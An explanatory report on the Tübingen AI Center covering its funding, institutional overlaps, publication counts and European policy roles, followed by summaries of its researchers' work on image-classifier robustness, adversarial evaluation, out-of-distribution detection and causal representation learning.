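# The Tübingen AI Center: its record in trustworthy machine learning and its influence in Europe

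## What is the Tübingen AI Center, and what part does it play in European AI?

The Tübingen AI Center is a research centre for machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The University of Tübingen, in south-western Germany, hosts it in cooperation with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS), a basic-research institute with campuses in Tübingen and Stuttgart. The German research ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg fund the centre.

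The Tübingen AI Center's main subject from the start has been robustness, a model's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from its training data, whether by chance or because of an attack. The centre uses the word more broadly, to include generalising to new situations, learning from few examples and inferring cause and effect. Robustness is part of trustworthy machine learning, which is research on making learned models reliable, explainable, fair and accurate about their uncertainty. A related problem is AI alignment, which means making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their designers and users intend. The centre promises "more robust, efficient, and accountable learning systems" in its statement of aims, which does not use the word "alignment".

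### From a four-year grant to a permanent institution

The centre began as a project funded by the German federal government, which in October 2018 chose Tübingen, Berlin, Dortmund and Munich as sites for new competence centres in machine learning. Tübingen was to receive about 6.6 million euros over an initial four years, according to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen to host one of four new Competence Centers for Machine Learning* (2018). Matthias Bethge, a professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning, coordinated the project. To illustrate the choice of subject, the announcement described how software that keeps violent pictures off social media can misclassify a violent picture as safe if it is slightly pixelated. The plan also included benchmark competitions, in which research groups compete on a precisely defined problem, and a junior research group on protecting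 sensitive data.

Since 1 July 2022 the centre has had institutional funding, which supports the organisation itself and does not end with a project. The Baden-Württemberg Ministry of Science, Research and the Arts' *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022) put the sum at just under 20 million euros a year from the federal and state governments together. That is roughly twelve times the first grant's average of 1.65 million a year, although the earlier figure covers only federal money. Theresia Bauer, then the state's science minister, defended the expense mainly as a way to compete for staff, arguing that permanent funding allows a long-term research strategy and better jobs.

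The Tübingen centre moved to permanent funding on the same day as four other university centres, in Bavaria, Berlin, North Rhine-Westphalia and Saxony. The federal government sets aside up to 50 million euros a year for all five, according to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI, 2025). An even split would give each centre 10 million, about half of what Tübingen receives. DFKI is the sixth member of the group and is funded through federal projects instead. The OECD's *Network of German Centres of Excellence for AI Research* (2025) lists Tübingen and the other five as one network, and the federal ministry's *Artificial Intelligence* (BMBF) calls them the nucleus of German AI research.

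The Tübingen AI Center announced on 9 July 2026 that Philipp Hennig had become director, alongside Bethge and co-director Bernhard Schölkopf. Hennig has worked in Tübingen since 2011 and helped establish probabilistic numerics, a field that treats the result of a numerical calculation as an estimate with its own uncertainty. Schölkopf, who works on causality, co-founded MPI-IS and still runs a department there.

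### Whose work counts as the centre's?

The main difficulty in judging the centre is that its researchers can hold posts at several organisations, so three or four of them can truthfully announce the same good paper as their own. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS), Schölkopf directs its Empirical Inference department and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a separate institute described below, and is an affiliate professor at ETH Zurich, besides co-directing the centre. Wieland Brendel, who studies robust vision models, is a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute and a research group leader at both the centre and MPI-IS, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026).

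Two other bodies draw on the same people as the Tübingen AI Center. The Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science" is a university research programme on using machine learning in the sciences. Cyber Valley, founded in 2016, is a regional consortium of universities, the Max Planck Society and companies such as Bosch and Amazon. The centre's machine-learning cloud serves all three, with 430 active users in total.

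The affiliations printed on a paper are the best available guide to which organisation it belongs to. A paper is part of the Tübingen AI Center's record if its authors list the centre as an affiliation. If a member of the centre publishes under the university or MPI-IS alone, the paper is "work by a member of the centre" rather than "the centre's work". A paper from an ELLIS Institute group belongs to the institute, even if the group leader holds a second post at the centre, though that post is worth mentioning. Everybody works in the same town, but the organisations have different funders and purposes, and readers need the distinction to know what 20 million euros a year of public money has produced.

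Published paper counts do not separate the centre from the organisations around it. The Cluster of Excellence counted 35 papers at NeurIPS 2023, one of the field's leading conferences, and Cyber Valley counted 46 for 2022. Both numbers are cited as evidence of Tübingen's strength, but neither is a count for the centre. More recent lists give titles and authors, which show how far the bodies overlap. For NeurIPS 2025, the University of Tübingen's *39 papers at NeurIPS 2025 accepted* (2025) covers the cluster, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *San Diego or Copenhagen* (2025) lists 26 contributions. Twelve titles appear on both lists, and two more papers have the same authors under a changed title. For ICML 2026, another leading conference, the University of Tübingen's *ICML Papers 2026* (2026) has 32 entries for the cluster and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) lists 26, of which 14 appear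 on both lists.

| Body | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of Excellence, Tübingen | 39 | 32 |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | 26 | 26 |
| On both Tübingen lists | 14 | 14 |
| Different papers on the two lists together | 51 | 44 |
| Munich Center for Machine Learning | 51 (38 main track, 13 workshop) | 88 (72 main track, 16 workshop) |

Adding the two Tübingen figures would therefore overstate the NeurIPS total by more than a quarter and the ICML total by almost a third. The cluster's list also cannot be used in place of the centre's. Shiwei Liu, who joined the ELLIS Institute in 2025 with a second affiliation at the centre, has six papers on the institute's ICML list, none of which are on the cluster's.

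The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), one of the other five German centres, is the natural comparison. MCML (2025) lists 38 papers at NeurIPS 2025, excluding workshop papers, against the cluster's 39. For ICML 2026, MCML (2026) reported 72 main-track papers, more than twice the cluster's number and well above the 44 on the two Tübingen lists combined. Berlin's centre is smaller on this measure, with 18 contributions listed in BIFOLD's *NeurIPS 2025 Conference Contributions* (2025). None of these figures is adjusted for staff numbers, so they indicate size more than quality. Double counting also occurs between cities. A paper on recourse explanations, which tell people how to change an algorithm's decision about them, is on the Munich list and both Tübingen lists.

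### ELLIS and the ELLIS Institute

Many claims about Tübingen's importance in European AI rest on ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. ELLIS is a network of machine-learning researchers that began in 2018. Its founders wanted a European research organisation modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. By January 2022 it had 34 units in 20 countries and a Europe-wide doctoral programme, according to Cyber Valley's *Startschuss für das erste ELLIS-Institut in Tübingen* (2022).

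Tübingen researchers were involved in ELLIS from the start. MPI-IS credits Schölkopf with launching the ELLIS Society in April 2018, and the Tübingen AI Center describes Hennig as a founding member of ELLIS. The centre itself is very unlikely to have started ELLIS, because its first grant began on 1 October 2018, about six months after the society's launch. The credit belongs to individual researchers and to MPI-IS, where Schölkopf was already a director. The centre and ELLIS do share an outlook. In *Tübingen*, ELLIS's local unit writes that current systems generalise badly, need many examples and cannot infer causes, and the centre defines robustness by the opposite abilities.

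The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a more tangible result. In January 2022 the private Hector Foundation, set up by Hans-Werner Hector, committed 100 million euros over ten years. That is ten million euros a year, equal to about half the centre's public budget. The state of Baden-Württemberg added 25 million and agreed to house the institute and run its administration. The institute aimed to attract researchers from abroad to the state by offering them unusual freedom and flexible terms. It opened on 1 July 2023 with Schölkopf as founding director.

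The institute is legally and financially distinct from the centre, but the two work closely together. ELLIS's *Institute Tübingen* states that almost all the institute's group leaders hold a second post at MPI-IS or the centre. Several of its research groups work on AI safety, a subject that the 2018 plan for the centre did not mention. The arrangement benefits the centre, whose researchers gain privately funded colleagues. But some of the work most often associated with "Tübingen" since 2023 belongs primarily to the institute.

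The founders would like to repeat the model. When the federal research minister visited in March 2025, Schölkopf argued that Europe needs "at least ten to fifteen world-class AI research institutes". The examples at the time were Tübingen and Finland.

### Projects, companies and experts on loan

OpenEuroLLM is the clearest example of the Tübingen AI Center taking part in European AI policy by carrying out a project. This consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres is building open-source language models for European languages. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, and "open-source" means that anyone may inspect and reuse the data, code and finished model. Work started on 1 February 2025 with money from the European Commission, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* gives the budget as 37.4 million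 euros. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-leads it.

The Tübingen AI Center's *Open-Source Large Language Models for Transparent AI in Europe* describes two tasks for the centre in the OpenEuroLLM project. The centre helps to train and evaluate the models, and it leads the work of building a community around them, which includes coordinating advice from an international board of experts and maintaining ties with businesses. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists the ELLIS Institute among the partners, so this project too includes two Tübingen bodies. The institute has its own team working on pre-training (the first, long phase of learning from text) and post-training (the later phase that turns the result into a usable assistant).

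The first results came out in February 2026. The Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM* reports reference models for various languages, each with two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Developers can use them as a baseline when comparing languages or testing a new method. The project used further models of the same size to work out how much of each language to put into the training data. With outside partners, it also built MixtureVitae, a collection of web text under licences that permit reuse. MixtureVitae matches or beats well-known collections that lack this legal advantage, and is strongest on mathematics and code. It may be the year's most useful result for a project that wants to comply with European law.

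These are preparations, though. In March 2025 the centre described the goal as a model at least comparable to those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A year later the consortium was planning a model with eight billion parameters "by next summer", and a larger one after that. It had secured time on four European supercomputers but needed more time. Its coordinator, Jan Hajič, said computing power for the final models remained a significant challenge.

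KE:SAI, the Franco-German partnership of May 2026, is a non-profit laboratory for "physical AI", meaning systems such as robots and self-driving cars that act in the real world. Its researchers want to build compact world models, which predict how surroundings will change, so that robots can learn cheaply in simulation. Their first milestone is a fully open self-driving system. The partners are the ELLIS Institute and Kyutai, a Paris laboratory that is providing the initial funding. The Tübingen AI Center contributed people but is not a partner. It published the news because two of the founders belong to it: Schölkopf, its co-director, and Andreas Geiger, a computer-vision researcher on its faculty.

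The center has closer links to two start-ups. In July 2026 SPRIND, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams for the first stage of its Next Frontier AI Challenge, a competition meant to produce three European AI companies worth billions within 24 months. An international jury selected the teams from applicants in more than 30 countries (Next Frontier AI, 2026). Two of the three German teams came from Tübingen, and each receives three million euros. Ontic Labs, whose founders include Brendel and the Tübingen professor Georg Martius, is developing a model for robots that learns from video how physical objects behave. Feyer, with the Tübingen professor Mario Krenn as scientific director, builds AI systems that design industrial hardware.

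The Tübingen AI Center's *Breakthrough for two University of Tübingen AI startups* lists the centre as a participating institution for both companies, alongside the Cluster of Excellence and, for Ontic Labs, MPI-IS and the ELLIS Institute. Cyber Valley likewise describes the two companies as spin-outs from several of its partners. The centre made a modest but real contribution of its own through Peter Gehler, its professor for machine learning engineering and technology transfer, who supported the teams with their applications. Both companies had only just begun work.

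In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Schölkopf to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which assesses the technology's opportunities and risks for governments. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places. Under the UN's terms, members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so Schölkopf represents neither Germany nor any Tübingen institute, although the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Scientific Director Bernhard Schölkopf Joins UN Global AI Panel* (2026) describes him as "representing Germany". The panel warned in a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

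The International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, is a similar case. The British government commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition. Maksym Andriushchenko, who leads a safety research group at the ELLIS Institute, was one of three chapter leads and oversaw the chapters on what AI systems can do now and may do later. Schölkopf was a senior adviser, as in 2025. Chapter leads have considerable influence on how governments see the evidence, and senior advisers have rather less. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs tragen bei zum International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents both men as the institute's investigators and notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

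Michèle Finck's appointment to the Scientific Panel under the EU's AI Act comes closest to legal power, but the centre cannot claim it. Finck, a legal scholar, joined the panel in July 2026. Its 60 independent experts help the European Commission and national authorities apply the law, according to Digital Watch's *EU strengthens AI Act enforcement with new expert bodies*. The panel advises on when a general-purpose model presents a systemic risk, and such a finding can lead to restrictions on the model or its withdrawal from the European market. The University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) identifies Finck as a member of the Cluster of Excellence.

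Evidence that the centre has shaped a decision is much weaker. Its best documented attempt to do so came when Cem Özdemir, then federal research minister, visited on 14 March 2025 (Cyber Valley, 2025). The centre used the visit to discuss a national AI strategy. Its researchers asked for quick funding of hand-picked teams, perhaps through SPRIND, to build large models for public use, and for flexible access to computing power. Bethge told the minister that Germany was "ten times too slow". The centre's account of the day includes many recommendations but no commitment to adopt them. SPRIND's 2026 competition resembles part of the advice, but this is weak evidence that the advice had any effect. A year after Özdemir's visit, officials from the federal ministry's department for "Technological Sovereignty and Innovation" came to hear about the research in talks and a discussion (Tübingen AI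 Center, 2026).

Ministers usually justify their funding by citing "technological sovereignty", roughly the ability to build and run key technologies without depending on other powers. Özdemir called the competence centres "crucial" to it. In May 2026, by then head of the state government, Özdemir welcomed KE:SAI as a step towards "digital sovereignty". Two months later, on becoming director, Hennig said more bluntly that "Europe is on the backfoot in this key domain." Most of the evidence supports Hennig's assessment. OpenEuroLLM's first models were small and the project was short of computing power, and the centre's own cloud runs on processors from the American company Nvidia. According to the Tübingen AI Center's account of the 2025 visit, Bethge said that Germany could hardly match investment on the American scale, but that one billion euros a year would already achieve a good deal.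 The centre's annual budget is about a fiftieth of that.

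## What have its researchers shown about robustness?

Robustness research in Tübingen has mostly concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers there have examined which features of a picture a classifier relies on, how easily an attacker can fool it, and how confident it is about pictures unlike its training data. Their main papers date from 2018 to 2024, and other groups were still working on all three problems in 2025 and 2026.

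### Texture, shape and shortcuts

In 2018, convolutional neural networks (CNNs) were the standard design for recognising images. The common explanation for their success was that they combine edges into parts, and parts into the shapes of whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this explanation on four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

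The team began with silhouettes and outline drawings, which keep an object's shape but remove its texture. The networks did much worse than people, but this result was ambiguous because CNNs tend to do badly on any type of picture missing from their training data. The team therefore made more natural-looking pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another. Ten people and the four networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, and the team told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

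People chose the shape in 95.9% of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The share was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Many answers matched neither cue because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

The team then gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these stylised pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. Its design had not changed, so most of the bias must have come from the training data. A second test supports this. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of stylised ones. Small patches of texture are enough to classify most of ImageNet, so training on it does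 little to make a network learn shape.

Stylised training also made networks more robust. Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary and stylised pictures lowered a standard measure of its errors on corrupted images from 76.7 to 69.3. The network improved on 13 of 15 types of corruption, including noise, fog and snow, although none of them appeared in the training data. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

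The paper appeared in November 2018, within weeks of the start of the centre's first grant, and its acknowledgements list other funders, so the university laboratories of Matthias Bethge and the vision scientist Felix Wichmann deserve more of the credit than the centre does.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues treated texture bias as one case of a general problem. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those in the real world. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into a training set and a test set, which makes the two statistically alike. An overfitted rule works only on the training set. A shortcut also works on the test set but, unlike the intended rule, fails on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data.

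The team illustrated this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons swapped positions. It had learned to classify the objects by location, whereas a person would have used shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, and so did counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

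Shortcuts also occur in medicine. One classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common the disease was there.

The shortcut paper mainly synthesizes earlier findings, and its definition of a shortcut depends on human judgement, since somebody has to decide which rule was intended. But it draws a sound practical lesson, that a high score on an ordinary test set is weak evidence about which rule a network has learned. A gap between intended and learned behaviour is also a central concern in AI alignment.

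*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) continues work on the original bias by altering the network's pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring parts of an image.

### Measuring resistance to attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under every permitted small change. For CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small pictures in ten categories, an attacker may usually shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such changes are meant to be too small to alter what the picture shows.

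Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, and calculating the exact robust accuracy is impractical for networks of useful size. Researchers therefore run attacks and count how many images the classifier still gets right. Each successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image, but a better attack might have succeeded on some of the others, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

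Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. One attack makes it mislabel 300 of these, so its measured robust accuracy is 60%. A second attack succeeds on 50 of the remaining 600, and the figure falls to 55%. More attacks could lower the figure further, but none can raise it. The inventors of a defence therefore have an incentive to test it with weak attacks, which make it look better.

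Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that weak testing was widespread. The most popular attack at the time, projected gradient descent, changes an image step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and pulls it back whenever the change exceeds a set limit. The result depends heavily on the step size, which the tester chooses.

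The attack can also fail because of how it measures error. A classifier scores each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a large number leaves every decision the same, but it pushes the highest probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and a fragile classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein replaced the usual error measure with a ratio that does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. It divides the gap between the correct category's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall.

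Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- two gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, one using the usual error measure and the other the new ratio;
- an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- an attack that uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries to the classifier.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. One published model shows why the combination matters. It classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. The gradient attack with the usual error measure reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but the four attacks together reduced it to 40.2%.

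Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 whose output involved no randomness, 48 scored lower than the original papers reported, and the other differed by 0.03 percentage points. Thirteen models lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The worst result was for a classifier of handwritten digits, which fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. All nine evaluations of defences that added randomness also came out lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

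Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, held up much better. A well-known version from 2018 lost only three points, and several newer defences that had claimed record results turned out to be weaker. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since passing it does not prove that a model is secure.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard. Researchers at Tübingen, Princeton and EPFL in Lausanne worked on it together; Maksym Andriushchenko, now at the ELLIS Institute, was then at EPFL. The leaderboard standardised the attack, the datasets and the size of the permitted changes. It excluded models that give an attacker no usable gradient, have random components, or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because these features often make standard attacks fail without making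 the model much safer.

The restrictions make scores comparable, but they could also exclude a good but unusual defence. Researchers might also design defences specifically to beat AutoAttack, so the leaderboard accepts results from attacks tailored to a single model as well. In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 model classified 92.2% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 66.6%. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, which makes it one of the clearest cases of Tübingen research becoming common practice.

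### Confidence about unfamiliar images

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the category it predicts. Ideally, confidence would drop on an out-of-distribution input, so that a person or a backup system could take over. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, instead become more confident far from their training data. The centre's grant, then little more than two months old, supported part of the work.

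A ReLU network consists of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass a positive input on unchanged. Because each unit's response is made of two straight pieces, the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every category's score follows a straight-line formula.

Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it away from the training data along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never returns to it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, the score of category *k* is

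score*ₖ* = α*sₖ* + *aₖ*

where the slope *sₖ* and the constant *aₖ* no longer change. The category with the steepest slope outgrows all the others. The network's probabilities depend on the differences between scores, and these differences grow without limit, so confidence in the leading category approaches 100%.

If two categories have scores with slopes of 2 and 1 and constants of zero, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The proof requires only that no two categories follow lines with identical coefficients in the final region. Dividing all the scores by a fixed "temperature", a common correction, slows the rise in confidence but does not stop it.

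The theorem does not directly apply to valid images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum and a ray soon leaves the set of valid images. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real pictures. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its categories.

They reduced the problem by adding random noise images to the training data and penalising high confidence on the small variation of each that made the model most confident. Confidence on house numbers, which look very different from the training images, fell to 26% with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to the training images but from other categories, it stayed at 76%.

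Later papers from the same group gave guarantees instead of measurements. The first was *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), by Alexander Meinke and Hein. Their method adds a statistical model of the training data to the classifier and guarantees that confidence falls as inputs get far from that data. It gives no useful guarantee for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

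*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) addressed those closer images with a method called GOOD. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take if an attacker changed every colour value by up to 1% of its range. For example, if an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is −2, the result must lie between −1.2 and −0.8. Passing these intervals through every layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence, and training then lowers that limit. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten categories, GOOD guaranteed that no permitted change could raise confidence above 22.7%. With ten categories, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

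GOOD reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinary network of the same design, but this comparison leaves out the accuracy lost by using a shallow network. Both networks had to be shallow because the intervals become too wide to be useful in deep ones, and deeper networks were already reaching 95%.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this cost by splitting the task. All three listed the centre as an affiliation, so this paper is clearly part of its record. Their method, ProoD, uses an ordinary deep classifier together with a small separate network that estimates the probability *q* that an image is familiar. With *K* categories, the final probability of each category is

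*q* × (classifier's probability) + (1 − *q*) × 1/*K*

Because the classifier's probability can never exceed 1, a guaranteed ceiling on *q* also limits the final confidence. If *K* is 10 and *q* cannot exceed 0.2, confidence cannot exceed 0.28. Only the small network needs the interval calculation. A constraint on that network's final layer also prevents the runaway confidence described by the 2018 theorem.

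Meinke and colleagues compared the methods by how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The detection score in the table is the percentage chance that a random CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than a random photograph of a house number. The true worst case lies between the last two columns.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Detection score | Score under attack | Guaranteed score |
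|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

ProoD provides its guarantee with almost no loss of accuracy, but the guarantee is modest. Its guaranteed score of 53.3 is far above zero but only slightly better than random guessing. On the harder CIFAR-100 task, the guaranteed scores were between 9 and 23. GOOD may resist attack better than ProoD, since its true worst-case score could be anywhere between 43.4 and 76.8.

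The guarantee covers only small changes to unfamiliar images, so an attacker can still make ProoD misclassify a familiar one. Training requires a suitable collection of unfamiliar images, and the extra network increases the classifier's memory use by up to a third. Any working system also needs a confidence threshold below which it rejects an image. Neither ProoD nor any other method at the time could give a useful guarantee on how many manipulated images would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

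The tests caused part of the difficulty. *In or Out?* (2023), another paper with funding from the centre, reported that common collections of "unfamiliar" images included objects from ImageNet's own categories. The tests had therefore penalised detectors for correct decisions, and many detectors worked better than researchers had thought. Most were still unreliable with an arbitrary classifier, and many combinations of detector and classifier failed even simple checks. The paper introduced a cleaner test set, NINCO, with 5,879 images that its creators inspected by hand. Other researchers have used it, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a reliable benchmark.

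### Has scale solved the problem?

One objection to this work is that it describes small models and that larger ones no longer have the problem. The main evidence for this is CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match pictures with captions from hundreds of millions of examples on the web. CLIP did far better than ImageNet networks on sketches, paintings and other unusual images. This seemed to contradict the shortcut paper's 2020 prediction that larger datasets would not remove shortcuts.

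But a collection that large may already contain the kinds of image that the tests treat as new. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), a Tübingen group first tested the effect of near-copies by removing training images that closely resembled the test images and retraining the model. Its performance barely changed, which suggested that CLIP did generalise.

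Some of the same researchers then challenged that conclusion. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, pointed out that removing copies of particular sketches leaves many other sketches in the data. At least 6.4% of the images in the earlier "cleaned" collection were still renditions (drawings, paintings and similar pictures). The team labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a program to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to build a set of 57 million photographs. They also removed wrongly sorted images from the test sets.

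| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The relative drop was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise came from training on similar images.

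This is strong evidence about CLIP, because the comparison holds the size of the dataset and the design of the model constant. The team trained only one fairly small version of CLIP and tested only one change of style, so applying the result to the largest current models requires extrapolation. They also found some real generalisation, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Someone who only wants a program that recognises sketches may not care why it succeeds, but the reason matters in conditions that the training data do not cover, such as a rare kind of accident or a new type of medical scanner.

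More training data helps models resist attack, and RobustBench marks the models that used extra data because it gives them a clear advantage. Yet *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 comparison of robust and ordinary models, showed that robust models still classify unaltered images substantially less accurately. The gap has narrowed over the years but remains large on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

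## What have they shown about causality and about explaining models?

Shortcuts such as a hospital's metal token are correlated with the right answer in the training data but have no causal connection with it. Causality researchers in Tübingen try to separate such patterns from the processes that generate the data. They work mainly at MPI-IS, while much of the research on explaining models began at the university.

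### Interventions and independent mechanisms

Weather stations at higher altitudes record lower temperatures, by roughly one degree Celsius per 100 metres. Altitude and temperature therefore help to predict each other, but causation runs only from altitude to temperature. An intervention, which is a change somebody makes to one variable from outside, reveals this direction. In an example from *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), lifting a thermometer with a balloon changes the temperature it measures, but heating a place does not change its altitude.

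Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, used the same example to explain why causes matter for generalisation. Suppose one dataset comes from Austria and another from Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the two countries, but the physical process that makes high places cold stays nearly the same. For altitude *A* and temperature *T*, the combined distribution can take two forms:

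P(*A*, *T*) = P(*A*) × P(*T* | *A*) = P(*T*) × P(*A* | *T*)

Both are correct within a single country. From one country to another, only P(*A*) changes in the causal version, while both parts of the other version change.

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of high stations and 20% of low stations are cold in every country. In a country where 50 of 100 stations are high, 45 high stations and 10 low ones are cold, so a cold station has an 82% probability of being high. In a country where only 10 of 100 stations are high, 9 high stations and 18 low ones are cold, and the probability drops to 33%. A model that had learned to infer altitude from temperature in the first country would usually be wrong when it classified a cold station in the second as high. If a model had instead learned how temperature depends on altitude, that rule would still hold, and only the share of high stations would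 need updating.

The general version of this idea is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, where a mechanism is the way one variable depends on its direct causes. Under this principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another. Schölkopf and colleagues added the hypothesis that small changes in circumstances usually affect only a few mechanisms. If so, a model built from the true mechanisms should need fewer examples to adapt to a new setting, because most of its parts still work.

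The principle also implies that extra examples of a cause, without the matching effects, should not help a model predict the effect, whereas extra examples of an effect may help it predict the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues cite earlier experiments consistent with this.

The example is simplified, because latitude also affects temperature, and in the German weather records the mountains are all in the south. A model that left out latitude would therefore learn a slightly wrong effect of altitude, and the error would show up in a country with its mountains in the north.

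### Learning the variables from raw data

Causal analysis can start from variables that somebody has already chosen and measured, such as altitude and temperature. Causal representation learning is the attempt to find the variables, and the mechanisms that connect them, in raw data such as the pixels from a camera. Schölkopf and colleagues proposed it as a research programme in 2021. Schölkopf, Francesco Locatello and Stefan Bauer gave MPI-IS as an affiliation, and their co-authors were in Montreal and at Google, so the programme belongs to MPI-IS more than to the university or the centre.

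In one of their illustrations, a finger moves and causes a cube to fall. This changes many pixels but very little in a description of the objects' positions. The programme would train a network to compress each picture into a few variables, apply the causal mechanisms to them and reconstruct the picture. Training could favour variables that give a simple event a simple description, guided by the hypothesis that few mechanisms change at once.

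The main obstacle is identifiability, which is whether the data are enough to determine the hidden variables. Without further assumptions they are not, because infinitely many sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well. Suppose an object's size and brightness determine every picture, and the two are independent and follow the same bell-shaped normal distribution. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are then also independent and normally distributed, so a model that used these instead could produce exactly the same pictures equally often. It would be a poor causal model, because changing only the object's size would change both of the model's variables, and more pictures of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

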